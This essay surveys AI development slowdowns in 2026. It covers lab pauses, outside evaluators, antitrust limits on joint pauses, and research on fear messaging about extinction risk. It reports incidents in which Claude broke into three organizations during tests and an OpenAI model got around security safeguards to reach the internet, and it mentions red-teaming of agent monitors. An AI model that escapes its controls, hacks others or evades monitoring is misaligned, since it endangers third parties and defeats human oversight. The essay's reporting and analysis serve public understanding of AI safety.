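AI progress accelerated in the three years after lab leaders signed the statement on extinction risk. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best model's score was 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024 and 167 in September 2026. It rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21. Epoch dates the acceleration to about April 2024, after which the score grew roughly 90 percent faster.

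Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Not all of that money is for AI, and the total doesn't show what the companies would have spent if nobody had signed the statement on extinction risk.

The statement did little to slow Anthropic. The company grew from roughly 50 people in 2022 to around 500 by 2024, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In March 2024, ten months after Amodei signed, it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

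Anthropic did hold back some finished models in those years. TIME estimates that its decision not to release the first Claude in 2022 probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In early 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team raised concerns that the model might give detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Amodei told staff to take as long as they needed to check, and that the model turned out to be less risky than they had feared.

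Both were delays in releasing a finished model. A company that withholds a model loses sales, but its researchers can still use it to build the next one. Only a delay in training or research slows improvement in the capabilities of the company's best system.

### The delays of 2026

Employees asked for a slowdown before their chief executives did. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter about pacing the development of the most capable models. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a critic who wanted slower development but objected to some of the letter's wording. The critic thought avoiding outcomes that "will kill a lot of people" was a much more pressing reason to slow down than realizing AI's potential. The letter also mentioned using the time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which the critic called "a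 little vague". A more concrete use would be to greatly improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The incidents of that summer forced several companies to stop some of their work. On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

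Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its AI, Claude, on July 30. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked into three organizations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices, for several weeks.

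OpenAI paused work again in September after one of its internal models, Lotz reports, got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to September 20. OpenAI ended that training run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. On September 28, according to KTVU, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns about unauthorized behavior.

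Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Concern about cyberattacks |
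| June | Anthropic | Use of its most advanced models | Nearly three weeks | Government order |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude's break-ins during tests |
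| September | OpenAI | Training and other tool use by its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | A model's escape to the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorized behavior in tests |
| By September | Meta | Release of Muse | Not stated | Safety and security concerns |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Chosen in advance |
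| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Chosen in advance |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build its successor | 14 days per model | Chosen in advance |

A delay after an incident is weak evidence that a company would slow down voluntarily, because even an airline that cared only about money would ground its planes after a crash to satisfy customers, insurers and regulators. OpenAI's August and September pauses were delays of this kind, although stopping quickly is still better than carrying on. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. But it came a week after the September escape, when a second public failure would have been very damaging.

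Anthropic's delay of its next model is the only clear case of a company postponing a large training run without an immediate emergency. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous collection of data. Amodei said on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He insisted that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. But Anthropic had discovered its own models breaking into other organizations four months earlier, so it had plenty of warning.

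The company is using the time for specific work, which answers the complaint about vagueness. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and model operations teams, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few employees can access. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

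### Whether the evaluators have started work

Outside evaluators could tell the public whether a company that says it has slowed down has done so, though they can't stop a training run. Amodei promised in September to let them work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

METR's staff had started work by mid-October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six of them had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

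Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators wrote that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that fears losing a large customer has a reason to be lenient.

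OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect such behavior. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it can't remove a finding simply because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

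Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the program falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators get the material each assessment needs rather than an employee's general access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the program as a result of the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff may also make the evaluators' work harder. In October it fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account in the CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to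 talk to them, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to.

Shorter visits had already proved useful. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

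### What six weeks buys

By a rough estimate from Epoch's figures, Anthropic gave up about 1.7 points of progress on Epoch's index by waiting six weeks. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and 14.5 × 6/52 is about 1.7. That is about a tenth of the 17 points the best score rose in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, which METR counts in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows by about 27% in six weeks. If the delay postponed all progress by six weeks, Anthropic's best model at a given date might handle 8-hour tasks instead of about 10-hour ones.

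Both estimates are probably too high, because progress continues when pretraining stops. Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller research runs were continuing and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all.

METR's report of November 5 suggests that this continuing research matters a lot. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, under an arrangement separate from the embedded evaluators. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, they found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and thought most of it came from AI's help with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up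 its own development?*. Postponing one large pretraining run leaves most of that help in place.

If we take the 1.9 at face value, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in almost 23 months. Even if a six-week wait stopped all progress, the figure would fall to about 20 months, and the company would still be moving much faster than it did in 2025.

The timing of the acceleration is awkward for Amodei because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last two in the weeks around his September call to slow down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the acceleration appears only when these internal models are counted. This helps explain why Epoch's index, which relies on models outsiders can test, shows steady growth over the same period. Withholding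 models from the public can slow a race, but it can just as easily keep outsiders from seeing that the race continues.

METR's estimate has weak points. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic also removed so much from the report that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. Because of this tradeoff, the public knows least about the pace of AI development where it is changing most.

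Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the speedup has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. If her reading of the policy is right, the delay to January may be less cautious than the policy requires.

One company's delay may also fail to slow the industry, because the best model from any company sets the frontier. If Anthropic leads by three months and waits six weeks, the frontier advances six weeks late. If it leads by two weeks, a rival overtakes it and the frontier advances only two weeks late. If it isn't leading, its delay doesn't affect the frontier. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of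 a six-to-twelve-month lead.

A delay could still affect rivals indirectly. They may feel less pressure to hurry if Anthropic isn't about to release something better, and a slower leader gives followers less to copy. But they may also see a chance to get ahead. Google announced a new top model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

The 14-day wait could matter more in the long run, because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each had depended entirely on its predecessor's help, a two-week wait would have stretched the cycle from six weeks to eight, slowing progress by a quarter. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would more than double the cycle. In practice, researchers can keep working with the older model during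 the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

The rule also has an obvious gap, because staff can use a new model for safety, security and alignment work from the start, and the company decides what counts as such work. Better methods for making a model follow instructions, for example, improve its alignment but also make it a more capable assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a skeptical software engineer, compares the wait to a list of rules for AI agents. One of the writer's own agents twice broke a rule on such a list, even though the rule was in capital letters.

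### Whether the delay cost Anthropic anything

Tech Trenches makes the best case that the delay was mostly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before it listed its shares.

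Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share sale, where it reported putting off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The blogger accepts that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. METR's staff inside Anthropic could presumably confirm the January date too, if the company's terms let them publish it.

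Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On the day of the essay, the shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Critics can take the rise as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a sacrifice.

The share price is weak evidence for that. Investors who had read the prospectus knew about the delay before the shares traded, so the opening price probably reflected it. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close that day, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could now write faster with Claude's help. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce,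 Adobe and Workday fell in response.

Slower spending might please some investors. Pretraining is expensive, so starting in January may move costs out of Anthropic's first quarter as a listed company. But if Anthropic had already committed to paying for the chips, it would save little by leaving them idle, and it could use them to serve customers instead. A personal blog post from June, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), argues that an industry-wide pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. That concern applies much less to Anthropic's own delay, which left its competitors free to catch up.

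Withholding finished models probably cost Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month over the first nine months of 2026. If an earlier release would have raised that by only 5 percent, the four-month delay cost several hundred million dollars, many times the $20 million Anthropic gave to a political group that supports AI safeguards. The 5 percent is a guess, and Anthropic let some large corporations use Mythos in the meantime. It has since delayed the general release of some newer models too, which Amodei described as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

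A sacrifice on that scale is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that AI development slowed, because Anthropic's researchers could still use the models its customers couldn't buy. The November delay is a smaller sacrifice, but it at least affects training. Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

The listing will make such choices harder. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Few such companies have sold shares to the public, and those that have are much smaller, so nobody knows how well that status protects a chief executive whose delays cost shareholders money. Amodei promised at the opening bell to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary".

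### Why the companies can't easily slow down together

A joint slowdown would keep rivals from catching up with a company that waits, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements without considering any justification, such as a deal between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise among AI companies to train weaker models, or to release them later, closely resembles a limit on output.

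An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court said that competitors couldn't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, and that such arguments belonged before Congress. AI companies would be making much the same argument, with higher stakes, if they defended their agreement by saying that racing might kill people.

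In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most capable models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, told American regulators that the main test for cooperation between competitors should be whether it hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, companies could easily justify sharing safety test results but might not be able to justify agreeing to delay their models.

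An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests two ways around the obstacle. Congress could explicitly protect safety cooperation, as it already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Or the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The second option is quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. It also might not cover an agreement on the pace of development, since the article proposes it for research.

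Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, and a government can order every company to slow down without any agreement between them. The antitrust problem is therefore a better excuse for the lack of a joint pause than for the lack of individual ones, and it is a reason to prefer a law over a pact. Tech Trenches mocked Anthropic's June position, which depended on every rival doing the same, as a pledge the company would never have to keep. The November delay doesn't depend on what rivals do.

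Even a legal agreement would need a way to catch cheaters. A company can hide a training run more easily than it can hide a factory, and rivals who suspect each other will keep racing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the models depend on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Embedded evaluators could help monitor a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at companies that haven't let them in.

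Nvidia also has a stake in how fast AI developers move. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported Amodei's September call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump disagreed with it. Data centers brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). Huang can't stop a model developer from waiting six weeks, but he can sell chips to its competitors and argue in Washington against new limits.

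How much a slowdown would hurt Nvidia depends on the kind of slowdown. A legal cap on the computing power companies use to develop new capabilities would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Amodei considered such a cap in his November essay but preferred a rule blocking models that pass a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Under that rule, a company could still buy as many chips as it liked and use them for safety research or to serve customers while it waited.

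## Whether starker language would persuade or backfire

In the autumn of 2026, Altman and Amodei asked in careful words for slower AI development. Some of their current and former employees think they were too careful. These employees want company leaders to say in public, plainly and with numbers, that AI may kill everyone, as the leaders reportedly say in private.

### What the employees said

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his posts.

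Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from present models is low. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

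Marcus Williams, who works on safety at OpenAI, gave a much higher figure. He wrote that extinction within a few years looked very likely unless governments regulated AI or the companies agreed to slow down together. Sada El-Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات* reported that, when asked for a number, he said 70 percent within three years. He also called regulation or a slowdown very possible, so his overall estimate must be lower than 70 percent. If, for example, he saw an even chance of a slowdown that cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40 percent.

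The companies' leaders used milder words that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei didn't repeat what Coxon had said, and in an essay that weekend he laid out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

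The executives' numbers are not obviously lower than the employees'. Amodei's 25 percent is higher than Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent, but Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which a listener could take to mean a severe recession.

Other insiders have since given blunt estimates. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its non-profit foundation in September. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports what he told an audience two months later.

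| Speaker | Estimate | What would happen | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10%, "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Paul Christiano | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
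| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | If developers build smarter-than-human AI; no date |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The insiders' estimates also differ widely. Spread evenly over time, a 10 percent chance in a decade is about 1 percent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), and a 70 percent chance in three years is about 33 percent a year (1 − 0.3^(1/3)). The real gap is smaller, because Hubinger gave only a minimum and Williams assumed that nobody would intervene, but a skeptical listener could still reasonably conclude that nobody knows. The choice of period also affects how alarming a number sounds, since "about 1 percent a year" seems much milder than "10 percent within a decade" even though the risk is the same.

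### Amodei's case for careful words

Amodei explained his restraint in his January 2026 essay, months before Coxon resigned. He blamed off-putting language for the backlash after 2023 and 2024, and objected that the loudest voices had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He thought the issue had become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked" as a result. He concluded that people should discuss the risks in sober language that can hold up when political fashions change. Lawfare described this approach sympathetically and thought it would guard against premature action.

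Amodei didn't name the people he had in mind, but one may be Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be prepared to enforce limits on AI computing with air strikes on data centers. That probably did alarm many readers in a way that put them off his argument.

But it is hard to show that this kind of language caused the backlash, since the 2024 election is a simpler explanation for the change in Washington. In 2023, when the language was at its starkest, YouGov found almost no gap between liberals and conservatives, but it found a wide one in 2026. Sober language also drew a hostile reception when Popular Science suggested that even the restrained 2023 statement was hype.

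Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Amodei treats a high estimate of the risk as if it were sensationalism. Greenblatt agrees that some people who think the risk is very high are unreasonable, but he says the same of some who think it is low, and argues that neither fact affects how large the risk is. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent, and he wished that Amodei had answered the Anthropic employees who also think the risk is much higher. He also suggested that someone skimming the essay might not realize that "destroying humanity" could mean that most people die.

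Greenblatt also wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what is politically possible now. If a leader tones down his recommendations to avoid a backlash, readers can't tell whether he thinks stronger measures are unjustified or only unpopular. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained more sharply that Amodei was blaming overly pessimistic people for the backlash.

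Calo raised a separate worry in 2023, that alarming words could speed up the race with China. The Week reported that Trump answered the September warnings by saying "whoever wins with AI wins". But he had said similar things before, and later that month he agreed to hold talks with China about superintelligence, so it isn't clear that the warnings influenced him either way.

There is also a good case against giving percentages at all. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called them "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Hinton has said that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.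 Most other people hear it as they would an airline's warning of a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove this problem, because listeners then have to guess what "serious risk" means. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range, and that vague verbal hedges reduced trust more. Their figures were mostly about facts such as unemployment, not the risk of extinction. Still, an executive could say "somewhere between 5 and 40 percent, and I'm guessing" without much fear of ruining his credibility.

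### What experiments show about fear

In a 2015 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues examined whether frightening messages persuade people or make them stop listening. They combined 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average recipient ended up further in that direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired.

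The messages worked better when they described a severe danger likely to affect the listener, and when they included advice on what to do about it. They also worked better when the recommended action was a one-time step, such as getting a vaccine.

These results support blunt language about how bad the outcome could be, but the September posts gave ordinary people almost nothing to do. Coxon urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions". Hubinger said there was no plan. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Williams came closer to what the research supports, because he paired a terrifying number with two ways to avoid the outcome and said they were achievable. ControlAI similarly gives people a letter to send to their representatives.

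Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were about familiar dangers such as smoking and disease, which people already believe in. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested messages about a more contested subject, global warming. People who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical about global warming after reading a message that ended in catastrophe, but not after reading one that ended with possible solutions. The samples were small, so this is weaker evidence than the meta-analysis, but it fits the same advice to state the danger and then say how to prevent it.

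Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments are closer to the subject of AI, and they found no sign that stories about catastrophe made people reject the idea. But they compared those stories with other AI stories or with none. An executive chooses between saying "AI could go very badly" and "AI could kill everyone", and the experiments didn't compare those two statements.

### What experiments show about the speaker

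The argument for having executives say these things relies on the idea that people believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an argument about the powers of the courts and the police, attributed either to a convicted criminal or to a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for giving the courts less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for giving them more.

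Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that how persuasive a speaker is depends on what people expect the speaker to say. Their participants read a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. They judged him less biased and more convincing if they had expected him to side with the company, or if he was speaking to its supporters. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, whom people expect to doubt climate science.

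An AI executive gets this benefit only if listeners think the warning hurts him, and many do. But some of the press treated even Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" for Anthropic's share sale, according to Axios, and others called it a communications gaffe. People who saw it as a gaffe were more likely to think Hubinger meant what he wrote.

Coxon was in a better position. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, so he had nothing to gain by raising its value. Christiano's warning was unexpected for a different reason. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had long believed AI would improve fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. When someone with that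 view says that most people could die, listeners can't attribute it to habitual pessimism.

None of these experiments tested an AI executive as the speaker, so applying them to Altman or Amodei takes some guesswork. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a warning in measured words, stark words, or stark words with a number, attributed to either an executive or an employee. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of these six groups, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each, or about 9,400 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three studies. The researchers would also need to question people again weeks later, since a backlash takes time to develop.

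### Warnings that don't come true

Stark warnings often include dates. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he told the Wall Street Journal that in aggressive scenarios things are "out of control already" by the end of 2027. If those dates pass without disaster, people may ignore later warnings.

Research on false alarms suggests that this drawback is real but moderate. In the laboratory, Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks, canceled the threat, and found that they reacted less strongly when he threatened them again. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

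Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. People trusted the advice they received less and followed it less often when it included many more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of freezing. This is some of the best evidence for the demand that executives use numbers, because someone who hears "20 percent" is less likely to feel deceived when nothing happens than someone who hears "this is coming".

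Suppose a listener is undecided between Christiano's 20 percent for the coming year and a skeptic's 1 percent, and gives each view even odds. If the year passes safely, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that Christiano was right only from 50 to about 45 percent:

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.45

The same calculation gives about 24 percent for Williams's 70 percent against a skeptic's 3 percent over three years. Higher numbers put the speaker's reputation at greater risk, as they should. But Williams's estimate assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so if companies slow down a little and Congress passes a modest law, nobody will be able to say whether he was wrong.

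Seeing a tornado arrive after a warning teaches people to take the next warning seriously. Extinction warnings can't gain credibility this way, because nobody would survive to learn that the warning was right, and any warning that people live to check will have been a false alarm. Executives can partly avoid this problem by also predicting smaller events that would come first. For example, people will be able to judge Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet by September 2027.

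### September 2026 as an uncontrolled trial

That month allows a rough comparison of the two styles, because employees and executives warned about the same danger within a few days of each other. The comparison can suggest which reactions are possible, but not how much the wording contributed to them, because the attack on Hugging Face had already made people nervous and Coxon's resignation was itself news.

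The blunt words got far more attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, which paddo calculates is 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Yoshua Bengio's similar warning in May 2026 and the July letter on pacing, signed by about 1,400 employees of AI companies, had drawn nothing like the same public reaction. According to The Next Web, that week stood out for the scale of the response and the seniority of the people who echoed Coxon, not for the argument itself.

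The warnings drew attention, but some headlines reported them inaccurately. Sada El-Balad's headline said that AI threatened humanity with extinction within three years and left out Williams's condition, although the article included it. Aaj Tak's headline, *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, also left it out, but the Hindi article explained that 70 percent was one man's conditional estimate. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's number and his ten-year period in the headline. A short, plain estimate seems more likely to be reported accurately in a headline than a conditional one.

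Commentators reacted very differently to the blunt words. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) claimed that demand for regulation had risen enormously since Coxon's post. That was a columnist's impression after three days, and the polls from that month can't confirm it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) was more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, has co-founded an AI company.

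The executives' measured words got a more respectful hearing from some of the establishment press. According to The Week, the Financial Times wanted their call to become a "watershed moment" because they had been competing as hard as they could to advance AI. The experiments on surprising speakers would predict this reaction. National Review reacted to the same facts in the opposite way, suspecting that the companies wanted protection. When Denver7, a Colorado television station, asked Samuel Jay about the executives' statements, Jay, who directs AI strategy at a local university, said people should give "a little bit of credence" to those who work on the technology.

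Careful language didn't protect Amodei from the charge of self-interest, either. Quartz had already described his measured January essay as a "positioning statement".

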